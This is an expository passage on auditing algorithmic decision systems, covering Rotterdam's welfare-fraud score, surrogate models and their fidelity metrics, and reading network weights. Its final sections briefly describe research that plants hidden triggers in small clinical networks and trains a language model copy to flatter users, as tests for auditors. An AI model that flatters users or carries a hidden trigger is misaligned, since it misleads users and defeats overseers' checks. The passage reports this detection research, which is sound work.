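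Coin flips stop helping when a rule has many conditions. A rule with 17 yes/no conditions fires in one coin-flip query out of 131,072, which is no better than the random sample of people. SPEX and ProxySPEX also have difficulty with such rules. Even if the auditor explains a person who meets all k conditions, the rule's effect is spread over 2^k parity terms, each 1/2^k the size of the effect. With three conditions, there are eight terms, each one-eighth of the effect, which the methods can find. With ten, there are 1,024 terms, each about a thousandth of the effect. For a person who meets none of the conditions, there may be nothing to find, because the switches only mix that person's values with the reference values. Inputs with many possible values are also harder, since a rule about one postal code in a thousand fires only when a query contains that exact code.

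An auditor can sometimes search adaptively, using the results of earlier queries to choose later ones. This works if each condition raises the score a little by itself, because the auditor can keep each change that raises it and then look for the next. If the score doesn't change until all the conditions are met, the earlier results don't help the auditor choose what to try next.

In that situation, information from outside the queries helps more than additional queries. Complaints from people who received inexplicable decisions can supply the first case. The operator's documentation may list overrides, and source code shows any that programmers wrote. If the model consists of decision trees and the auditor has the file, a program can read every condition in it and list the paths that lead to extreme scores, without sending any queries. A neural network contains no such list of conditions,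 so a trigger hidden in its parameters is much harder to find.

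## A complete audit of a 315-input system: Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an audit of the score that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The auditors had the model file, so they could run as many queries as they liked. Not having the results of the city's investigations limited their conclusions more than the number of inputs did.

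### How the score worked

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the city's model in 2017, and the city took over its development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports describes the version used in 2020 and 2021 as a set of 500 gradient-boosted trees with up to nine yes/no questions each. The software added up the values from all the trees and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the person was breaking the rules. The city ranked all recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation, but it investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year because it skipped some it had examined recently.

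The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighborhood, about 20 measures of language, and dozens of counts of appointments and messages. Another 54 came from caseworkers' personal judgments, some about a recipient's appearance. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), the team's article with WIRED, explains that the city turned any written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as its opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed into the score.

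The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The records did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. In the city's evaluation, the model was 50% better at finding violations than random selection. Random checks find a violation in about 21% of cases. If the 50% is a relative increase in that rate, the model would find a violation in about 32% of cases, and about two-thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. The model's accuracy curve was only slightly better than chance. After looking at the curve, the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh if the city's figure is right.

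### What the city released and what it withheld

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material. It sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests to authorities in a dozen countries, according to its summary, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city first released the model's training code, the list of inputs with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for the city's data scientists. It added the model file in autumn 2022, when it faced possible court action.

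The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with a histogram of each input. In the page's source code, the reporters found the rows of training data, without names, phone numbers or postal codes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters decided to keep it until publication. Feathers points out that the public got a full picture of the system only six years after the city started using it and two years after the city stopped.

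The leaked rows did not include the fraud labels, which record whether each investigation found a violation. The city refused to supply them. It also would not say how it had selected the people in the training data, or how many of its welfare recipients had a migration background.

### Two tests for every input

For the first test, the team scored the real people in the training data and compared groups, such as women and men. It counted the top 10% of these scores as high-risk. If 17% of a group had high-risk scores, the group was over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

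For the second test, the team copied the whole dataset, changed one input for everybody and scored the copies. To test gender, it made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the second, and left the remaining inputs unchanged. The average score in each copy is a point on a partial dependence plot. Two copies for each of 315 inputs would mean computing about 8 million scores, which is feasible for an auditor who has the model file but probably not for one who must send each query to the operator.

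The two tests gave different results for the same input:

| Comparison | Real groups | Only this input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Over-representation of parents among high-risk scores | 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
| How often people who had not passed the Dutch requirement were high-risk, relative to those who had | almost 2 times | more than 1.5 times |

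Being recorded as a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02, but the women in the data scored on average only 0.01 higher than the men. Other differences between the two groups must have offset about half of the effect. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the women may have had better Dutch, though it did not establish this. An auditor who compared only the two groups' average scores would have underestimated how much being recorded as a woman raised the score.

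The same auditor would have made the opposite mistake about parents. Parents were heavily over-represented among the high-risk scores, but changing only the inputs for parenthood had a small effect. Most of the over-representation came from other things that parents tend to have in common, such as having been in a relationship.

The second test had to account for the many inputs that depend on each other. For example, a record that lists someone as a parent with no children is impossible, so the team changed those two inputs together. The team found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the city's code and examining the data. It also treated the nine inputs for city districts as one, since a person can live in only one district.

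Some inputs had thousands of possible values. For the number of days at the current address, the team tried 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. It avoided ranges such as 11 to 100 days because a tree might split in the middle of one, and the range would then mix people whom the model treats differently. But few real people had lived at their address for exactly 1,000 days, so the comparison of real groups had little data at that value.

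As a check, the team repeated both tests on artificial records. It fitted a statistical model to the distribution of each input and the correlations between inputs, then used the model to generate new records. Most results were similar, but the gender result of the first test reversed, with men slightly more likely than women to get a high-risk score. The second test still showed a clear penalty for women. A likely reason for the reversal is that the artificial records did not reproduce all of the correlations between gender and the other inputs.

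### Age and language

Age had the largest effect. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The city's own evaluation had also ranked age first, with nearly three times the importance of the next input.

The training data were also weakest for the youngest recipients. People under 27 make up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample of 12,707 would include about 880 of them. The training data had 52. If about half of those 52 had broken a rule, the margin of error for the group's true rate would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points, which is more than the entire effect of age on the average score. The model may have extrapolated some of the pattern from data on older people, since scores fell steadily with age.

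The effect of language was spread over about 20 inputs, and changing any one of them would have shown only part of it, so the team changed the inputs for Dutch proficiency together. When the team set everyone's Dutch to poor, 2.22 times as many people had high-risk scores as when it set everyone's Dutch to good. Passing the Dutch-language requirement, which the Netherlands imposes on welfare recipients, had the largest effect of any single language input.

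The model did not use ethnicity or place of birth, so these inputs mattered mainly as proxies. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The city's audit office had already warned in 2021, in *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), that low literacy could act as a proxy and that the city had too few safeguards against biased results. But language is an imperfect proxy. Among the real people in the data, Turkish and Dutch speakers were both under-represented in the high-risk group, while people whose spoken language was coded 0 were over-represented. About half the people in the data had that code, and the city did not know what it meant.

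### Profiles instead of every combination

The team could not test every combination of 315 inputs, so it built profiles of plausible people. It chose characteristics that had raised scores in the single-input tests and that matched what reporters had learned from more than a dozen interviews with people who had been investigated. For each profile, it made one copy of the dataset per combination of the chosen values.

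One profile, called Sara, was a single mother with money problems. To show how her characteristics affected a person's position in the risk ranking, the team started with a typical 30-year-old man and changed his record step by step. Position 30,000 is the highest risk, and the top tenth starts at 27,000.

| Change to the record | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Woman instead of man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
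| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

These changes involved only eight of the 315 inputs. A second profile, Yusef, described an Arabic-speaking migrant who shared a flat in a neighborhood where many migrants lived and whose caseworker doubted that he would find a job. When the team gave the same man Yusef's characteristics, he moved up 11,931 places, also into the top tenth.

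The positions are approximate because the team did not have the real scores. It instead generated 30,000 random ones with the mean and standard deviation that the city had provided. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps, because scores are most crowded in the middle of the list, and the same increase in score moves a person past more people there than near the top. The table therefore does not show that gender mattered more than money problems.

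The team then combined the two profiles, making everyone in one copy of the data a migrant mother and everyone in another a single Dutch man. More than 26% of the migrant mothers had high-risk scores, over five times the share among the Dutch men. The real welfare population had lower scores than the training data, so the true cutoff for the top tenth was lower too. With the team's estimate of that cutoff, nearly half of the migrant mothers were high-risk.

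This result shows how strongly a few characteristics could affect who was investigated, but it is not evidence that they interacted in the score, because a threshold can produce such a jump even when the effects only add up. One of the team's comparisons tests for an interaction. Being a woman added 0.018 to the average score of people with children and 0.022 to that of people without. These differ by only 0.004, so the effects of gender and parenthood were nearly additive on average. The differences may still be larger for individuals, since gender can raise some people's scores and lower others'.

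Because the reporters chose characteristics that already had high scores on their own, the profiles could also miss characteristics that raise the score only in combination. A tree with nine questions can combine up to nine inputs, and the profiles covered very few of the possible combinations. They are better evidence of how the model scored the people the reporters were concerned about than of how it behaves as a whole.

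Some of the copied records were also implausible. The team's rules excluded contradictions, such as a parent with no children, but not unlikely combinations, such as a person over 60 with a young child. Making everyone in the data a migrant mother created many of these unlikely combinations. The 26% is therefore the share of altered records with high-risk scores, and the share among Rotterdam's actual migrant mothers could be different.

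### Questions that remained open

Without the fraud labels, the team could not tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, or how often the model flagged innocent people in each group.

Even the labels might not have been enough, because the city had chosen some people for investigation at random, some after anonymous tips, and some because they belonged to a category under review that year, such as men in a certain neighborhood. Suppose 20% of both women and men break the rules, but the city picks men at random and investigates women only after tips, half of which are correct. The records would then show violations by 20% of the men investigated and 50% of the women, and a model trained on them would learn to give women higher scores. To rule this out, the team would have needed to know which people the city had chosen at random, as well as what the investigations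 found.

The findings also apply to only one version of the model. The city built a new version every year, and about 70% of the inputs in the 2020–2021 version were also in the 2017–2018 version. Gender and language were in both, but their effects could have differed.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the highest scores. The city said it had never run that script but had run similar tests. It changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It later agreed that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

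In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), a letter to the city council, the city disputed that the score selected people for fraud investigations, saying it selected them for periodic interviews about their benefits. Lighthouse Reports found that some selections led only to a check of documents, while others led to home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, accept that the interviews were formally separate from fraud investigations, but note that people could still experience an invitation as an accusation. The harm of being wrongly flagged depends on what happened at these interviews, and auditors cannot learn that by testing the model.

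El Aazani and colleagues also asked which inputs a city should be allowed to use, a question the audit had left open. Their advisory panel accepted age and missed appointments, but rejected gender, neighborhood, low literacy and number of children. So the panel found the input with the largest effect acceptable in principle, but rejected gender, which had a much smaller effect.

The city had meanwhile started on a replacement. In its privacy assessment, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), it planned to train the new model only on data about people selected at random and to use methods that would let officials explain an individual's score. By September 2023 the city had paused the work. It reported in its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, *Reexamining benefit recipients* (Municipality of Rotterdam), that it could not develop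 a model that fitted its policy.

The team published its artificial records so that others could repeat the tests. In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) used them to train new versions of the model and found that small changes to the data or their weighting could substantially change how often each profile was flagged. Versluis still had no fraud labels, so could not test whether any new version was more accurate.

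## Building a simpler stand-in model and measuring how well it matches

The Rotterdam team learned how the score treated particular inputs and profiles, but not how the model worked as a whole. To describe the whole model, an auditor can fit a simpler stand-in, which researchers usually call a surrogate, to the model's outputs and study that instead. The stand-in has to match the original closely enough to answer the auditor's question, and the usual measures of fit can look excellent even when it is badly wrong about some people.

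### Fitting and testing a stand-in

The auditor first chooses which cases to run through the system. A stand-in usually matches the system best where those cases are densest, so an audit of real decisions should mostly use real records. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generated cases by adding random noise to US census records, and about 73% of the generated cases broke physical limits, such as the rule that a capital gain can't be negative. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not lower that figure. The auditor may still need some invented cases to separate the effects of inputs that always move together in the records.

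The next choice is the stand-in's form:

| Form | What the auditor can read | What it copies badly |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The yes/no questions that lead to each output | Sums of many small effects |
| Rule list | If-then rules, of which the first that fits applies | Finely graded scores |
| Additive model | One curve per input | Interactions, unless it has pair terms |
| Linear, hinge and product terms | A formula | Abrupt steps |

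A tree can combine several conditions along one path, which suits a model with a few strong interactions. But to copy a sum of ten yes/no inputs exactly, a tree can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points, while an additive model needs ten weights and a constant. Deep trees also have little data in each branch. If each split halves the cases, ten splits of 10,000 records leave about ten per branch. An auditor who can query the model can create more cases that meet a branch's conditions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) did this, and its trees matched the audited models better than standard trees of the same size.

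Rule lists suit yes/no decisions with a few overrides. They get harder to read as they grow, because each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier rules.

A hinge term has the form β·max(x − k, 0). For example, 0.05·max(age − 60, 0) adds nothing up to age 60 and 0.05 for each year after that. Product terms represent interactions. The best additive copy of the toy model f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ had an R² of 0.89, but adding one product term makes the copy exact.

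To fit an additive model or a formula, the auditor usually chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared differences between its outputs and the audited model's. With 315 inputs and five coefficients per curve, an additive stand-in has 1,576 coefficients, and 20 pair terms from an earlier search for interactions add 500. At ten queries per coefficient, the fit takes about 21,000 queries. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) recommends this direct fit over combining attributions for individual cases, which are better suited to explaining those cases.

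The auditor then tests the stand-in on fresh queries, since a stand-in with enough terms can match the queries used for fitting almost perfectly but be wrong elsewhere. More terms usually improve the match but make the stand-in harder to read. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats this trade-off as minimizing the sum of the mismatch and a penalty for complexity. For the stroke models, Liu and Yang fitted an analyst's stand-in with 42 terms, which had an average R² of 0.959. The language model's copies, with about three times as many terms, reached 0.976, so the extra terms removed less than half of the remaining error.

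### What R² and the mean absolute difference hide

Let f(x) be the audited model's log-odds for a person, g(x) the stand-in's, and f̄ the average of f over the N test cases. Then:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

Mean absolute difference = Σ |f(x) − g(x)| / N

R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a stand-in that always returns the average. The mean absolute difference is in log-odds, so it shows the size of a typical error directly. Both are averages over everyone, so very different patterns of error can produce the same value. In this table, the audited model's outputs have a variance of 2.0.

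| Error in the stand-in | R² | Mean absolute difference | Stand-in's risk for an affected person whose predicted risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 too low for everyone | 0.99 | 0.14 | 27% |
| 1.0 too low for 2% of people | 0.99 | 0.02 | 14% |
| 2.0 too low for 0.5% of people | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5% |

In the second row, the average squared error is 2% of 1.0², or 0.02. Dividing by the variance of 2.0 gives 0.01, so R² falls by only 0.01. The mean absolute difference is even more misleading here, because it is lowest for the stand-in with the largest individual errors. The share of matching decisions can also mislead. If a system flags 10% of people, a stand-in that flags nobody matches 90% of its decisions.

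Liu and Yang's results show that a serious fault can have little effect on R². Their analyst's stand-in had the same form as their logistic regression, so it could copy the original model almost perfectly. It could not exactly copy some of the faults they planted, such as log-odds that were 1.0 too low for groups defined by two or three conditions. These groups made up 6% to 13% of patients, but the stand-in's R² was at least 0.968 for every version of the logistic regression.

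Errors can also cluster near a decision threshold. Burger trained a neural network on artificial data and fitted a separate stand-in around each of 50 points where the network's predicted probability was close to 50%. On a measure similar to R², the stand-ins averaged 0.74 across the surrounding region but only 0.26 close to the points they were meant to explain. Only about 4% of the test cases were that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

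*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared how well stand-ins matched models for different groups in four datasets. On law-school data, an additive stand-in for a neural network matched the network's predictions 13.5 percentage points less often for the worst-matched racial group than overall. In the other three datasets, the largest shortfall for any group was 1.5 points for additive and tree stand-ins, but 6.9 points for LIME, which fits a separate stand-in around each person. The worst-matched group was not always a minority, and giving each group equal weight in the fitting data did not reliably help.

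Balagopalan and colleagues also proved which errors matter when an auditor uses a stand-in to judge a gap in approval rates. If the stand-in's approval rate is 2 points too high for group A and 3 points too low for group B, its estimate of the gap is off by 5 points. Errors that cancel out within a group don't affect the gap, however large they are.

For each group of concern, an auditor should report the stand-in model's average signed error and the typical size of its errors. For small groups, sampling within the group keeps the number of queries down. The auditor should also report how often the stand-in's decisions match the original system's near the threshold, separately for people the system flags and people it doesn't.

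The auditor should check the largest errors separately. With 3,000 fresh random queries, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of people have an error larger than the largest one found. The auditor can also fit a small decision tree to the errors to look for groups that nobody thought to check. The tree should find the 2% group in the table if a few simple conditions define it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of cases with an acceptable match and marking the regions where the stand-in is unreliable.

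### Comparing a score with real outcomes

A stand-in can match a model closely and still predict real outcomes much less accurately than the model does. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted a linear stand-in to a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. The stand-in matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. The small part of the network's behavior that the stand-in missed was important for the network's accuracy.

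Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, proposed a method for including outcomes in the comparison, later called Distill-and-Compare. The auditor doesn't need to query the model, but does need records that contain both the score and what happened afterwards. The auditor fits one additive model to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same inputs and the same division of the data. If the two curves for an input differ, the score depends on that input differently than the outcome does. Tan and colleagues repeated the fits on many random splits of the data to estimate how much of each difference could be due to chance. They also rescaled the curves because scores and outcomes are in different units, so the size of a difference depends partly on the scaling.

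Tan and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had collected the data, which covered 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six inputs for each. The model of the score and the model of actual outcomes agreed on the effect of the number of prior offenses. But the score was low for defendants aged 18 and 19, whose actual reoffending rates were among the highest. The score was also higher for African Americans and women, and lower for White defendants, than the outcomes suggested. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome data may themselves be biased.

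The stand-in for COMPAS did not match it closely. Its typical error was 2.0 points on a ten-point scale, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.8, which implies an R² of about 0.5. A random forest did no better with the same six inputs, so the poor match probably comes from missing inputs rather than the stand-in's additive form. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its developer says race is not one of them. The stand-in's curve for race may therefore partly reflect factors missing from the dataset.

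*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) studied the effect of age without most of those factors. According to the documentation, COMPAS is linear in age, and all of its other inputs except age at first arrest can only raise the score. The lowest scores at each age should therefore lie on a straight line. They didn't, which suggests that the documentation was wrong or incomplete.

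Tan and colleagues also studied 42,506 loans from Lending Club, an online lender that graded each loan from A to G. The stand-in's errors imply an R² of about 0.97. Its curves for income and loan purpose were nearly flat, although both inputs helped to predict defaults, so they concluded that the lender probably ignored them. But the inputs also included the loan's interest rate, which Lending Club based on the grade. The stand-in could predict most of the grade from the rate, so those two curves might have been flat even if the lender had used income and purpose. An auditor should leave out inputs that result from the score.

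### When equally good stand-ins disagree

Stand-ins that match a model equally well can describe it differently. When Burger generated the cases for fitting differently, the stand-ins' coefficients changed without a comparable change in how well they matched the model.

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) show that equally accurate stand-ins can give different explanations, which can undermine an audit. They repeated an investigation of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organization that could collect listings but not query the ranking system. They trained five models to imitate the rankings and used Shapley values to measure how important each input was. All five models predicted between 69% and 72% of held-out cases correctly. In The Markup's random forest, the most important input was whether the product belonged to an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews.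 A random forest with different settings was just as accurate, but the order of importance was different. Amazon could therefore reply that a finding reflects the auditor's choice of stand-in. However, an accuracy of around 70% leaves a lot of room for different explanations, and models that matched the rankings more closely might have agreed more.

Their alternative fits one sum directly to the recorded outputs. For every subset J of the inputs, the sum should approximate the system's output C(x) when only the inputs in J are known:

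C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ f_j(x_j)), summed over the inputs j in J

G is the starting guess when nothing is known, and F converts the total to a probability if necessary. During fitting, the software hides a random selection of inputs each time. As a result, f_j(x_j) shows how much one's prediction of the system's output should change after learning the value of input j. On the Amazon data, this method also ranked the brand first, but unlike the Shapley values, it showed that being sold by Amazon was important too.

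The method needs no new queries, which Rawal and colleagues consider useful for regulators who can see a system's outputs but can't submit cases of their own. It also doesn't rely on how the model treats profiles of people who couldn't exist, which a dishonest operator could manipulate. In ten experiments with models designed to hide their use of race or gender, it ranked the hidden input first at least 89% of the time, while SHAP and LIME almost always failed to.

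The sum is itself a simple model fitted to the outputs, although Rawal and colleagues say that their method needs no stand-in. The method does remove the auditor's choice between many possible stand-ins. It measures how well an input predicts the output, so, like conditional Shapley values, it can credit an input that the system ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. The result for products sold by Amazon could likewise come from something else that those products have in common.

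### Proving that a few inputs settle a decision

Some additive models allow a stronger kind of explanation, a set of inputs that guarantees a decision as long as their values stay the same, whatever permitted changes are made to the others. Suppose an applicant's score is 1.0 above the threshold, and changes to five inputs could lower it by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. Fixing the last two guarantees the decision, because the other three could lower the score by only 0.6 in total. Fixing only one input would not be enough, because the other four could still lower the score by 1.5 or more.

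This calculation is easy because the effects add up. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that when some terms in an additive model built from neural networks depend on several inputs, finding the smallest guaranteed explanation is as hard, in the worst case, as it is for an ordinary neural network. This holds even if each term has only a small, fixed number of inputs. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and each check can be slow.

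They found two ways around this. The first takes the worst case of each term separately, even if that gives an input two values at once. Suppose an input that can be 0 or 1 appears in two terms. The terms equal −2 and 3 when the input is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. Their total is always 1, but the separate worst cases add up to −4. The resulting explanation is still valid but may include more inputs than necessary. The second way works when interacting inputs form small, separate clusters. It treats each cluster as a unit and finds the smallest explanation exactly.

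With small clusters, the explanations for a home-equity credit dataset contained an average of 21% of the inputs, compared with 55% and 62% for two simpler search methods. Each explanation took about 12 minutes to compute, so explaining 3,000 rejections one after another would take around 25 days. The guarantee also covered only small changes to the inputs, of at most 0.1 from the applicant's values on the model's scale.

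The method requires a prohibitive amount of computation as clusters grow, because it has to consider every subset of a cluster. A cluster of six inputs has 64 subsets, and one of 20 has more than a million. On a bike-rental dataset, the method solved every case when terms had up to three inputs but had much more difficulty with four. In a 315-input model with all possible pair terms, all the inputs form one cluster, so the exact method is impractical. Assuming the worst case for each term separately would still require nearly 150,000 bounds per applicant.

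These methods also need the model's parameters. An auditor without them could apply the methods to a stand-in, but the proof would then be about the stand-in. It applies to the audited model only if the stand-in's score stays further from the threshold than the stand-in's largest possible error, and random queries can't establish that error, however many the auditor runs.

### Whether a stand-in counts as an explanation

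Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations from stand-in models "must be wrong". If a stand-in matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and a reader doesn't know which explanations to trust. Rudin would rather operators used models that people can understand directly.

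Rudin's more serious objection is that a stand-in can match the outputs while using different inputs. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears nonlinear in age and may depend on race only through its correlation with other inputs. The same caution applies to the race curve from Tan and colleagues. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) similarly distinguishes matching a model's predictions from matching how it reaches them. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

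*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that science also relies on simplified models, which are useful as long as people know where they depart from reality. In Gallagher (2017), *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias*, the computer scientist Brendan O'Connor argues that if a company won't disclose how its system works, an approximation is a reasonable way to learn something about it.

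Rudin's objections are weaker when the auditor can query the audited model. One query shows whether the stand-in matches the audited model's output for a particular person. The auditor can also test whether the two models use an input in the same way by changing it in both and comparing the effects. If the stand-in adds 0.4 log-odds for renting, switching 1,000 real applicants from owning to renting should raise the audited model's log-odds by about 0.4 on average. An auditor who has only past records can't run this test, so Rudin's suggested name is more accurate for what they produce.

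An auditor can use a stand-in that passes these tests to answer a specific question, even if it is wrong about some individuals. Suppose two groups' average log-odds differ by 0.60, and years at an address accounts for 0.50 of that in the stand-in. If the stand-in's average errors in the two groups differ by only 0.05, and changing years at an address has the predicted effect in the audited model, the auditor can report that this input accounts for most of the gap. To tell a particular applicant why the lender refused them, the auditor would still need to check the explanation against the audited model for that applicant.

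## Reading the parameters directly

An auditor who has a model's parameters can compute its output for any case without using a stand-in. Understanding the whole model is harder, because few of the parameters mean much by themselves. The 500 trees in Rotterdam's score contained at most 4,500 yes/no questions, few enough for an auditor to read them all. But each person's score depended on all 500 trees, so no single question explains the score.

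Neural networks are harder to read than trees. An auditor can tell that a tree model doesn't use nationality if none of its splits test for it. A network usually has at least a small weight on every input, so the auditor has to work out whether those weights together have a meaningful effect on the output.

### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk from age alone, using two hidden units. Each unit multiplies age by a weight, adds a constant called a bias, and passes on the result only if it is positive:

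h₁ = max(0, 0.1·age − 5)

h₂ = max(0, 0.1·age − 7)

log-odds = −2 + 0.8·h₁ − 0.6·h₂

To trace the network by hand, the auditor first finds the age at which each unit switches on, by dividing its bias by its weight and reversing the sign. The first unit switches on at age 50 (5 ÷ 0.1) and the second at 70. Between those ages, the output is a straight line.

| Age | Units switched on | Change in log-odds per year |
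|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | None | 0 |
| 50 to 70 | First | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Over 70 | Both | 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.02 |

The predicted risk is therefore 12% up to age 50, climbs to 40% at 70, and then rises slowly, reaching 45% at 80. This description accounts for all seven of the network's parameters.

Reading the weights one at a time would have been misleading. Risk never falls in old age, though a reader might infer otherwise from the −0.6, because the second unit cancels only three-quarters of the slope from the first. Many different sets of weights can also produce the same function. Doubling the first unit's weight and bias and halving the 0.8 changes three of the seven parameters but none of the outputs, so an auditor can't compare two models by comparing their parameters.

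With two inputs, each unit switches on along a line instead of at a point, and the lines divide the possible cases into regions. Within each region, the output follows one linear formula. For d inputs and one hidden layer of m units, the number of regions is at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Each path from an input through a switched-on unit to the output contributes the product of its weights, and the sum of these contributions is the input's effect within the region. The table shows how quickly these numbers grow.

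| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Paths | Most regions possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 65 | 32 | 137 |
| 8 | 16 | 161 | 128 | 39,203 |
| 20 | 16 | 353 | 320 | 65,536 |
| 315 | 64 | 20,289 | 20,160 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A second hidden layer multiplies the paths again. With 315 inputs and two layers of 64 units, there are about 1.3 million.

Most of the regions contain no real people, since 10,000 applicants can occupy at most 10,000 regions. For any one applicant, the auditor can run the network once, note which units are on, and write down the exact formula that applies. Getting the same formula from queries alone would take 316 queries. But 10,000 exact formulas don't explain the model, and summarizing them is much the same job as fitting a stand-in.

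### The dispute over language models that read weights

In early November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that language models can do some of this reading. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small networks, of about 17,000 weights each, that had learned to play simplified video games. Astra named the right game every time, without running any code. In another experiment, it edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The group calls this ability weight-space programming and expects it to matter for both training and interpreting networks.

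The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the report had mixed two techniques. Honnibal checked each experiment and found that only three relied on reading raw weights without tools, all on networks with between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote and ran Python programs, and for the mathematics result it could also run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

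Qwen often got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space. The edit made this less common but did not add any mathematical ability. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, noticed that Astra had spent about eight hours solving a standard optimization problem by trial and error. Ordinary software solved it in a few minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

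The game test may also have been easier than it looked. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the prompt labeled the inputs, with names such as "agent" and "moving objects" for each square of the grid. Three lines of code turn the first layer's weights into a picture of which squares matter. In Breakout, for example, the weights for the player form a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, an open model running on a laptop also solved most of the test, giving correct answers for three of the games after about an hour each.

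The evidence for reading weights was also thin. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) credits the MIT group with releasing complete logs but notes that the game result rests on four correct answers. Astra also failed a test closer to an audit. It was given the weights of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model, one of which had learned to flatter its users, and failed to identify that copy in all four attempts.

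The successes were not just guesses, though. Liu and Yang cite a re-run by the Alan Turing Institute that reproduced the game result and found that accuracy dropped to chance when the weights were shuffled. The labeled inputs are not much of a problem for an auditor, who usually knows what the inputs are. The bigger limitation is that the test involved identifying only what a network was for, which an auditor already knows, and not where the network goes wrong.

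### Planted flaws in networks with eight inputs

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested that directly. Their networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each network takes eight inputs, such as the dose meant for the tumor and the limit for the spinal cord, and outputs whether the request can go to automated planning or needs a specialist. A written protocol with four rules gives the correct decision for every request. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of 16 units and 433 parameters in total.

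They planted three kinds of flaw, in 18 networks:

- Twelve networks ignored one of the four rules, because every training request that broke it also broke another rule.
- Three used a threshold for the spinal cord that was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose.
- Three had a hidden trigger that sent certain faulty requests to automated planning when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimeters.

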